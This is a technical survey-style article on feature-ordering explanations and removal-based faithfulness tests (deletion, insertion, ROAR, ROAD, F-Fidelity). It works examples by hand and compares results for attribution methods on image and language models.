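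A wider beam helps when the best ordering starts with a feature that scores poorly on its own. This happens if the example is changed to f = 0.3a + bc, again at (1, 1, 1) with 0 as the reference value and average distortion as the target. Keeping only a gives a distortion of 1.00, and keeping only b gives 1.69. With B = 1, the search picks a, still has a distortion of 1.00 at size two, and ends with an average of 1.00. With B = 2, it also keeps b, then adds c to b, which lowers the distortion to 0.09. The resulting ordering is b, c, a, with an average of 0.89.

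In Zhou and Shah's experiments, widening the beam from 1 to 100 raised the target score only slightly, from 0.697 to 0.720, and increased the time per sentence from 0.38 to 4.37 seconds. LIME took 4.75 seconds. Zhou and Shah shift the ranks to recover signs only after the search.

Because each term depends only on a set of words, an exact search doesn't need to go through every ordering. Two partial orderings of the same words have the same possible continuations, so the search can keep only the better one. For 19 words, that leaves 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets to evaluate. This is slow but feasible for a single sentence, and it would show how much beam search misses, but an exact search over 50 words would be infeasible.

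LIME can also add features one at a time, using a procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin call K-Lasso. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. If the penalty is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the regression one by one, and K-Lasso stops when K have entered. It then fits an ordinary regression to those K features, because the penalty makes the coefficients too small. The order of entry ranks the first K features and leaves the others unranked.

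In f = 0.6a + bc, with all eight on-off settings weighted equally, a enters first, then b and c enter together. The coefficients have the same order because a, b and c vary independently across the settings. When features are correlated, one of them can enter early as a stand-in for several. LIME normally shows users the refitted coefficients, so the order they see may differ from the order of entry.

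### Greedy ranking of image regions

Several recent methods for photographs make the problem smaller by ranking a few dozen regions instead of thousands of pixels. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a blank image and repeatedly reveals the region that raises a score the most, which amounts to a beam search of width 1. The order in which it reveals the regions is the feature ordering.

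The score adds four terms with equal weight. Confidence measures how certain the model is about the visible regions. Effectiveness is higher when the regions differ from one another. Consistency measures how well the visible regions match the target class in the model's internal representation. Collaboration measures how much of that match is lost when the same regions are hidden.

The image is divided into a grid of squares, and each region groups squares that an existing attribution method ranks similarly. With 25 regions, the search can reorder the regions but can't correct a mistake within one, so the final ordering depends partly on the earlier method.

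The theoretical case for greedy search depends on submodularity, which means that a region never adds more to a set than to a smaller set inside it. If a score is submodular, never falls as regions are added and starts at zero, a 1978 theorem guarantees that the first k greedy choices reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k regions. This holds for every k, so a single ordering would be reasonably good at every size, even if the best set of one size doesn't contain the best smaller sets.

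The property fails for the product bc, because feature c adds nothing to an empty set but adds 1 to a set that contains b. If the score is the output of f = 0.6a + bc, greedy search picks a first and then gains nothing from adding b or c, so it scores 0.6. The best pair, b and c, scores 1.0, so greedy search reaches 60% of the best score, which is below the guarantee. If the coefficient of a were 0.1, greedy search would reach only 10%. Interactions of this kind are common in images, where two halves of an object may mean little separately.

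Chen and colleagues state that their four-part score is submodular, but their proof assumes that each added region contributes to the explanation. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, argue that the usual combination of keeping and removing regions can't be submodular except in trivial cases. Let U be the set of all regions and G(X) the model's response when only the regions in X are visible. The combined score is

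$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Adding a region e to the empty set raises F by G({e}) − G(∅) + G(U) − G(U∖{e}). Adding e after all the other regions raises F by the same amount. If F were submodular, the gain from e could never grow as other regions were added, so it would have to be the same throughout. Each region would then have a fixed value regardless of the others, and sorting the regions by those values would give the best set at every size.

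The function f = 0.6a + bc is one of the trivial cases. The combined score gives a, b and c fixed values of 1.2, 1 and 1, twice their Shapley values. Interactions among three or more features usually break this pattern. The argument covers only two of the four terms in the 2024 score, consistency and collaboration, which measure keeping and removing features.

Greedy search can still work well, though the 63% guarantee can't explain why. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) maintains that it remains effective when submodularity holds only approximately, and Gu and colleagues agree that it does well in practice.

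*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers with the same short title as the 2024 paper, drops the claim and justifies its method, LiMA, by experiment alone. LiMA divides the image into 49 patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of relying on another method's ranking, as the 2024 method did.

LiMA also fills the ordering from both ends. Plain greedy search tests every remaining region before each choice, which takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 evaluations of the score. In each round, LiMA puts the best region at the front of the ordering and then looks among the eight worst for one to put at the back. This takes 805 evaluations, or up to 1,660 runs of the model. On two large models that relate images to text, Chen and colleagues measured the following costs per image:

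| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes | Seconds, CLIP | Seconds, LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 80 | 80 | 1.5 | 29 |
| SHAP, by sampling | 1,000 | 0 | 4.3 | 139 |
| LiMA | 1,660 | 0 | 8.8 | 199 |

A runtime of more than three minutes per image is acceptable for investigating a single failure but not for auditing a large collection. The amount of computation also still grows with the square of the number of regions, so doubling the regions roughly quadruples it.

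LiMA then converts its ordering into scores to show how much adjacent regions differ. The first region gets a base value, and each later region gets the previous region's score minus the absolute change in consistency plus collaboration when it is added. This rule can give an irrelevant feature the same score as one that accounts for a large part of the output. Suppose f = 0.6a + bc has a fourth input, d, which the function ignores, and the ordering is a, b, c, d. Using the output as the response, b scores 1 less than a, c scores 1 less than b, and d scores the same as c because adding d changes nothing.

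PhaseWin reduces the number of evaluations further. It tests all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, and compares the other regions' gains with that region's gain. It sets aside regions whose gains are far lower, compares the promising ones more carefully within a small window, and then starts a new phase. With fixed settings, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. Gu and colleagues prove that the result stays close to that of greedy search, provided that adding evidence never lowers the score and that a region adds little once a similar one is visible. Whether a particular classifier meets these conditions has to be tested.

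*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) questions whether a full ordering is necessary, since many applications need only the top k regions. Its method, TRACE, searches for that set first and extends it to a complete ordering only when a test requires one. Smaller sets then don't have to be nested inside larger ones, but the ordering depends on k.

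## Testing an ordering by removing or keeping features

All the search methods need a measure of how good an ordering is, and researchers use the same kind of measure to compare ordinary attribution methods. If an ordering is good, removing its top features should change the output quickly, and keeping only those features should preserve most of the output.

### The formulas

T_k is the set of the k highest-ranked features in an ordering, x∖T_k is the input without those features, and x[T_k] is the input with only those features. In both inputs, a reference value replaces each missing feature.

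The oldest of these tests is pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues first applied to single black-or-white pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They define a heat map as an ordered list of image locations. The test replaces these locations one after another, from most to least relevant, and records the output after each step. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in output:

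$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k)\big] \Big\rangle$$

L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A higher AOPC is better because it means the output fell early. Many recent papers report the area *under* the same curve, for which lower is better.

For text, the usual pair of measures comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. If T is the set of words that an explanation selects, then

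$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x[T])$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell without the selected words. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because the selected words alone then nearly reproduce the output. When a method returns scores instead of a selection, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and average the results, which they say "score a particular token ordering under a model".

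Macdonald and colleagues' relevance-ordering test starts with an input of pure noise, restores the real features from most to least relevant, and plots the distortion D(T_k) for every k from 0 to n. A good ordering brings the distortion close to zero after a few features. Like sufficiency, this is an insertion test, but it squares the error. If the kept features push the output above its original value, the distortion rises, while sufficiency becomes negative, which counts as a better score.

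Researchers use the word "deletion" for two different tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula for a deletion curve that removes the *least* relevant features first. Removing the bottom n − k features leaves the top k, so if both curves use the same reference value for removed features, this deletion curve is the insertion curve in reverse. The paper's two curves carry different information only because it follows a common convention of replacing removed features with zeros for deletion and with a blurred image for insertion.

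Running the model once per pixel takes a lot of compute, but Møller and colleagues show that a random sample of steps is enough to estimate the area. If the curve stays between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 200 random steps give an area within 0.1 of the true one at least 96% of the time, however many pixels the image has.

### Only the order counts

Zhou and Shah call a test value-agnostic if its result depends only on the ranking. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both value-agnostic, because the altered inputs depend only on which features come first. For a sentence of L words, such a test can return at most L! different values, one for each ordering.

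The test therefore uses only the order of the scores in a relevance map. Shapley values add up to the output, but this does not improve their result, and an explanation with badly wrong score sizes does just as well if the order is right.

For some order-only tests, the best method is also known in advance, so a researcher who trusts one of these tests has no reason to use another method. Zhou and Shah consider two examples. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision, and the other correlates the ranking with the effect of removing each word separately. They prove that occlusion is optimal for both, because it scores each word by the effect of removing that word alone.

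### One function, two winners

We can run both kinds of test by hand on f = 0.6a + bc. At (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the reference value, the full output is 1.6. The deletion score below is the average fall in output over four steps, from removing no features to removing all three. The insertion gap is the average shortfall from the full output over four steps, from keeping no features to keeping all three.

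| Ordering | Output after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 features | Deletion score (higher is better) | Output after restoring 0, 1, 2, 3 features | Insertion gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 1.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.05 | 0, 0, 0.6, 1.6 | 1.05 |
| a, b, c | 1.6, 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.6 | 0.90 |
| b, c, a | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.90 | 0, 0, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.95 |

The ordering b, a, c is the best for deletion and the worst for insertion. Removing b sets the larger term, bc, to 0, and removing a does the same to the other term, so the output reaches 0 after two removals. Restoring b and a brings the output back only to 0.6, because b contributes nothing until c is also restored.

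Shapley values give the ordering a, b, c, and occlusion gives b, c, a (or c, b, a, since b and c tie). The Shapley ordering does better on both tests. Its better result on deletion is a little surprising, because occlusion measures the effect of removing a feature. However, occlusion measures only the *first* removal, so its scores don't reflect that removing c has no further effect once b is gone.

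Zhou and Shah's beam search optimizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. In this example, the difference is 0.05 for the ordering a, b, c; 0 for b, a, c; and −0.05 for b, c, a. Zero is a natural baseline because a random ordering scores zero on average for any model, as long as both tests use the same reference value. This is because removing the top k of n features in an ordering leaves the top n − k features of the reversed ordering, so every deletion result is also an insertion result for the reversed ordering. The two tests therefore have the same average over all orderings, about 0.97 in this example.

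### The early comparisons

Samek and colleagues tested three methods on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values, stopped after 100 squares (15.7% of the image) and repeated the process ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older method that also works backwards through the network, came second. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the plain gradient, came last, and on one collection it did worse than a random order. Several of the researchers, including Bach and Binder, had developed layer-wise relevance propagation.

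In 2019 and 2022, Macdonald and colleagues tested their rate-distortion methods against layer-wise relevance propagation, sensitivity analysis, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but drops negative signals as they pass backward through the network. Deep Taylor decomposition is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The tests used convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time.

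| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Colour photographs (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Features per image | 784 | 150,528 |
| Images tested | 50 | 50 |
| Noise samples per image | 512 | 64 |
| Accuracy of the network | 99% | 93.5% |
| Best in 2019 | the original rate-distortion method, whose distortion fell fastest | the same method when few features are kept, but not at every size |
| Best in 2022 | the ordering variant | the average over several budgets, with its clearest lead when few features are kept |

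The 2019 result on photographs fits the design of the method, which looks for a small relevant set and doesn't try to order the other pixels. In 2022, Macdonald and colleagues published a version that averages maps for several budgets. It had lower distortion than the original at every size, but its curve rose and fell between about 30% and 70% of the features. They attribute this to the largest budget, which covered only a third of the input.

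The ordering variant was expected to do best on the digits because it minimises the same distortion that the test measures. It required too much computation to run on the photographs. The 2022 comparison doesn't independently confirm the 2019 one because it reused the 2019 results for all seven comparison methods.

Macdonald and colleagues published these results as curves with bands of one standard deviation, without a table of the areas under the curves. The curves show that the rate-distortion methods were clearly ahead, but readers can't get an exact margin from them.

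On text, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients, a random order and attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. On movie reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.142 for the gradient, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random order.

Zhou and Shah later tested more methods on RoBERTa, a language model, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. LIME again came first among the standard methods:

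| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the best difference | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

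Beam search ranks first in the last column, as expected, because it optimises that score directly. The random order scores close to zero, as it should. Occlusion ranks fourth among the five standard methods, although it is provably the best on the two tests that remove one word at a time.

### Choices that can change the winner

Two research groups can run "the deletion test" on the same model and explanations and find different attribution methods best, because the name doesn't specify several details of the procedure.

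The reference value can change which ordering scores better. With a reference of 0 in f = 0.6a + bc, the ordering a, b, c beats b, c, a on both tests. With a reference of 0.5, b, c, a wins both, with a deletion score of 0.575 against 0.538 (higher is better) and an insertion gap of 0.538 against 0.575 (lower is better). The choice also affects rankings on real networks. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods under nine reference values and found that the deletion ranking depended too heavily on the choice to be reliable. The insertion ranking was steadier on a convolutional network but varied somewhat on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches.

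One precaution is to choose the reference value in advance and then repeat the test with a different one. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for a recent type of image model, does this on 1,000 images, using the mean colour as the main replacement and a blurred image as the check.

The result also depends on the step size and the stopping point. After one removal in f = 0.6a + bc, the ordering b, c, a has lowered the output by 1.0 and a, b, c by 0.6, but over all four steps a, b, c does better. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, describes the same pattern in image classifiers. Integrated gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first and then stalled, so it could do better or worse than other methods depending on where the test stops.

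Published tests differ widely in the largest share of the input they remove or keep. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% of the image, while DeYoung and colleagues went up to half of the text in *ERASER*. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens, which omits the two smallest of the five sizes in *ERASER*. The same percentage also gives different numbers of tokens in texts of different lengths. The shortest texts in *ERASER* average 16 tokens, so 1% is less than one token.

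Ties matter most for sparse maps. Macdonald and colleagues break them at random, while Møller and colleagues use a fixed rule. A fixed rule such as reading order would remove tied pixels row by row, taking out whole parts of an object at once, whereas a random order scatters the removed pixels. The same map can therefore produce different curves depending on the tie-breaking rule.

Negative scores cause a larger problem. For f = a + 3b − 3c at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of 0, the features contribute 1, 3 and −3, and the full output is 1. Sorting by signed value gives b, a, c, while sorting by absolute value can give b, c, a. The signed order does better on both the deletion score (2 against 1, where higher is better) and the insertion gap (−1 against 0, where lower is better). But it does much worse on the squared distortion of Macdonald and colleagues, averaging 6.5 over sizes one and two,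 against 2.5 for the absolute order. The measures disagree because keeping only b and a gives an output of 4 instead of 1, which improves the insertion gap but adds a large error to the distortion.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) tests orderings on a real network by removing pixels from images of an 8 to turn them into a 3, and measures the change in the network's log-odds between the two digits. The paper's own method, FullGrad, scored 12.93 with signed values and 8.26 with absolute values. The gradient scored 11.92 and integrated gradients 10.81, so taking absolute values moved FullGrad from first place to last among the three methods. The standard deviations were about 20, so the differences between these averages are uncertain.

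Finally, a test can record the model's output score or its accuracy, meaning how often it still picks the right class. Suppose class 1 scores 3a + 2b and class 2 scores 4a. When a and b are both 1, class 1 wins by 5 to 4. Removing a lowers class 1's score by 3, but it still wins by 2 to 0. Removing b lowers its score by only 2, but class 2 now wins by 4 to 3. So a should come first if the test records the score, and b if it records accuracy. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses a linear classifier to criticise accuracy, because most relevance maps explain one class's score and ignore the other classes. Macdonald and colleagues plotted both distortion and accuracy in 2022, and their methods performed best on both.

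### Vision transformers and large language models

Most of the early image results come from convolutional networks, but researchers have since run the tests on transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tests four methods on a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. The test sets the patches to zero one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and subtracts the area under one curve from the area under the other. Removing the least relevant patches first is an insertion test read backwards, so this difference resembles the one Zhou and Shah use.

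Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the layers, and AGCAM combines attention with gradients. BiCAM is the paper's own method and shows evidence both for and against a prediction. The results are averages over five random seeds:

| Method | ImageNet, least relevant first (higher is better) | ImageNet, most relevant first (lower is better) | ImageNet, difference | VOC, difference |
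|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

BiCAM has the largest difference on both ImageNet and VOC, two collections of photographs, and the paper reports that its lead over every other method is statistically significant. But on ImageNet, AGCAM does slightly better than BiCAM on the standard deletion test, which removes the most relevant patches first. That test alone would have ranked a different method first on ImageNet, as in the example with three features.

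Layer-wise relevance propagation, which ranked first in the 2015 comparison, ranks third of four in this table. This doesn't contradict the 2015 result, because the table doesn't include the methods it was compared with then, the plain gradient and deconvolution.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image models, one convolutional network and seven variants of the vision transformer. The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and LIME. They conclude that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, and that some reverse. The number of methods that can run also changes, since their version of layer-wise relevance propagation worked on only one of the seven transformers.

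This benchmark is useful because it was designed to compare existing methods, while most of the other comparisons come from researchers proposing the method that won. But its evidence on removal tests is indirect. Besides faithfulness, it measures robustness, the computation required and how well a map matches the object in the image. Its main faithfulness measure removes random groups of features and correlates the fall in output with each group's total score, so the result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Nishankar and colleagues found that this measure barely distinguished between the methods.

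For a large language model, the features are usually the tokens of the prompt, and the output is the probability of a response that the researchers hold fixed. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests CAGE, a method that links attributions through the model's intermediate reasoning so that a prompt token can get credit for a step that later led to the answer. The main test used 500 examples from two datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Adding CAGE improved all five attribution methods tested, in all 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 11% and a maximum of 30%. On mathematics problems, with two smaller models added, the average gain was 16%. These results show that accounting for intermediate steps helps, but they don't establish which of the five methods is best.

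Newer comparisons often omit older methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) runs insertion and deletion tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, using six benchmarks and seven comparison methods. Only one of the seven, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers, is closely related to a method in the 2019 image comparison. Plain gradients, SHAP and LIME are absent, so results like these can't confirm or refute older rankings that include them.

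LIME led the earlier comparisons on text and still appears in some of the new ones. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses only LIME and a version of SHAP, partly because LIME did well in *ERASER*. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with LIME, occlusion and three others on six language models, using deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It uses seven prompts, too few to establish whether LIME's lead has carried over to large language models.

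## Whether removal tests show what the model uses

Researchers usually run a removal test to support a claim about the model, and the argument behind the claim has three steps:

1. If a model uses a feature, removing that feature changes the output.
2. Removing features in this order changes the output faster than removing them in any other order tested.
3. Therefore, this ordering shows best what the model uses.

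The first step is false when the model has a backup for a feature, because the model can use the feature even if removing it alone has no effect. If f = max(b, c) and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, although the function uses both. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one of the three adjectives is unlikely to change a classifier's decision. Tests that keep removing features partly avoid this problem, because the output falls once the last backup is gone.

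The converse of the first step is safer, because if replacing b alone changes the output, the function depends on b. The second step is a measurement whose result varies with the reference value and the stopping point, and it covers only the orderings included in it.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, because people take "uses" to mean that the model learned from its training data to rely on the feature, not just that its output depends on it. But removing a feature can also change the output because the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on.

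### Unfamiliar inputs

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the ImageNet photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held much of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the original network's fall in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

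Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem for removal tests, but they reject the usual reason. They argue that when a trained model becomes less confident after someone replaces some features, the replacement is unambiguously the cause, because nothing else changed. A model trained on inputs with replaced features might have answered differently, but it would be a different model.

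Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But a model's response to a kind of input it has never seen also depends on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers its training started from. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such responses "socially misaligned", meaning that the explanations convey a different kind of information from what people think they are getting.

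They illustrate this with BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. The tester removes a word by replacing it with a special mask token, which never appears in that training. Each word's score is the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask. Suppose the model rates "delightful" 95% positive. The word scores 0.05 if the random starting weights happen to leave the mask at 90%, and 0.85 if they leave it at 10%, even though the model has learned the same thing about "delightful" in both cases.

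This version of the objection is harder to answer because those who raise it accept that the model depends on the removed features. They deny only that the size of the fall measures something the model learned.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The tester uses the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image between 10% and 90%, with the average colour. The tester trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the method found the pixels that matter, even the new network should do badly.

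On all three photograph collections, removing the pixels ranked highest by three standard methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop) lowered the retrained networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. These methods did no better than an edge filter, which does not use the network. They had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. SmoothGrad was also no better than random, but two variants of it did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

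The experiment took considerable computation because it required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. Some of the datasets kept the top pixels instead of removing them, but this version of the test distinguished poorly between methods.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained networks, while the explanations describe the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, the pixels may have been useless or redundant, and ROAR doesn't show which until any other pixels carrying the same information are also removed.

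A retrained model can rely on different features from the original. Suppose a model has to estimate z from three columns, p = z + η, q = z − η and r = η, where η is random noise. The original model computes p − r, which is exactly z, so setting r to 0 makes its estimates wrong by η. But a model retrained without r can compute (p + q)/2, which is also exactly z, so ROAR shows no loss of accuracy when r is removed. That result shows that r is redundant in the data, even though the original model uses it.

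The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to validate ROAR have a similar structure. Only four of the 16 columns carry information about the label, and all 16 contain some multiple of the same random noise. When the 12 uninformative columns were removed first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative columns were removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, because the ordering was the worst possible. But a linear model fitted to such data will normally use the uninformative columns to cancel the shared noise. The original model probably did rely on them, and in that sense the test without retraining gave the right result.

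So ROAR mainly provides information about the data rather than the model. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes its own attribution method, makes the same distinction and describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

### What the shape of the removed region reveals

Retraining can also cause a good attribution method to get a bad score. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method will mark the object's pixels, and ROAR will grey them out. The retrained network can then use the position of the grey patch to answer, so its accuracy stays high, which ROAR counts against the method.

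Rong, Leemann and colleagues show in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that this happens on real images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network only on the masks that record which pixels an attribution method selected. For one method, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the full images.

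Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues then checked whether different versions of the test rank eight attribution methods in the same order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones:

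| Versions of the test compared | Constant colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

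When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the versions of the test hardly agreed. With neighbour averages, retraining made so little difference that ROAD leaves it out. This cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds and means that ROAD tests the original network. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients moved from last to first among the four versions of integrated gradients.

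Agreement between versions of a test is encouraging, but the versions could share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. They removed pixels from bird photographs in two ways that didn't depend on the model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with half the pixels removed at random and 28% when a single random rectangle covered half the image. The rectangle is far better by ROAR's standard, even though neither ordering contains any information about the network.

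They then blurred the maps from ordinary attribution methods with two simple filters that take only the map as input. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. For ROAD, the numbers were 76 and 78. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had reported the same effect for one method. Smoothing that method's maps raised its ROAR score to match those of two methods with smoother maps.

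Song and colleagues correctly point out that blurring can't add information about the model, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. But the blurred ordering isn't necessarily worse, because smoothing a noisy measurement can make it more accurate without adding information. Some of the 81 comparisons may reflect real improvement of that kind. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because there was nothing in it to improve. ROAD's way of filling gaps may contribute to the bias, since scattered pixels are easier to restore from their neighbours than a large block is.

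Song and colleagues suggest reporting the blurriness of each method's maps alongside its score, so that readers can see whether blurriness might explain why a method did better than others. They don't recommend abandoning either test.

### Preparing the model for removals

Another approach is to train the model from the start on inputs with missing features. In a method they call Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Inputs with removed tokens then resemble the training data, and no explanation influences the training. Across six text datasets, the method lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

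The change in test scores was much larger. On the SNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had scored 20.0 percentage points on sufficiency (lower is better), while Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, had scored 11.9. With the specially trained models, LIME did better than Anchors, scoring 27.1 against 31.0. Most methods also scored worse on comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make these tests easier because they make it easier to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

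*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar procedure to RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. In both cases, people test the same model they use, so the main objection to ROAR doesn't apply. However, someone has to choose this procedure before training. An auditor who receives a finished model can't retrain it without changing what she was asked to examine.

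*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the finished model on inputs with random features missing, up to a fixed share β of the input. The test then removes a random sample of the top-k features, never more than the same share of the input. In a 784-pixel image with β = 0.1, the limit is 78 pixels. If the top-k set has 200 pixels and the test would otherwise remove half of them, it removes 78 instead of 100. Because the sample is random, the order within the top-k set doesn't affect the result for that k.

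To validate F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The ordinary test sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched a known answer. These results are good evidence that F-Fidelity detects noise, but weaker evidence that it can correctly rank two different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, since neither is a noisy version of the other.

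F-Fidelity may also help decide where to cut off an ordering, which doesn't itself specify how many features are relevant. Zheng and colleagues show that if the attribution method is faithful, the score stays flat over certain ranges of k, and the size of the relevant set can be inferred from the length of these ranges. As with ROAR, however, the tested model is not quite the original, though a fine-tuned copy is probably closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

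### Winning by optimising for the test

A method can also score well on a removal test because its designers optimised it for that test. Zhou and Shah openly did this with a beam search, which beat LIME, SHAP and the other standard methods on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for sentences from film reviews. They ask why anyone who trusts these tests would use a method that wasn't optimised for them.

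A simple random search can score well on removal tests. Hase and colleagues tested one that draws random sets of words, computes the test score for each and keeps the best, with a budget of about 1,000 runs of the model. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The search looked for a separate set at each size, which is easier than finding one ordering that is good at every size.

The usual worry is that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it. An ordering might exploit a quirk of the formula, or find words that affect the output only in a few odd fragments of the sentence. Zhou and Shah looked for the first problem by scoring the same orderings on four tests that the search had not optimised:

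| Method | Decision changes when the top word goes (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the decision changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
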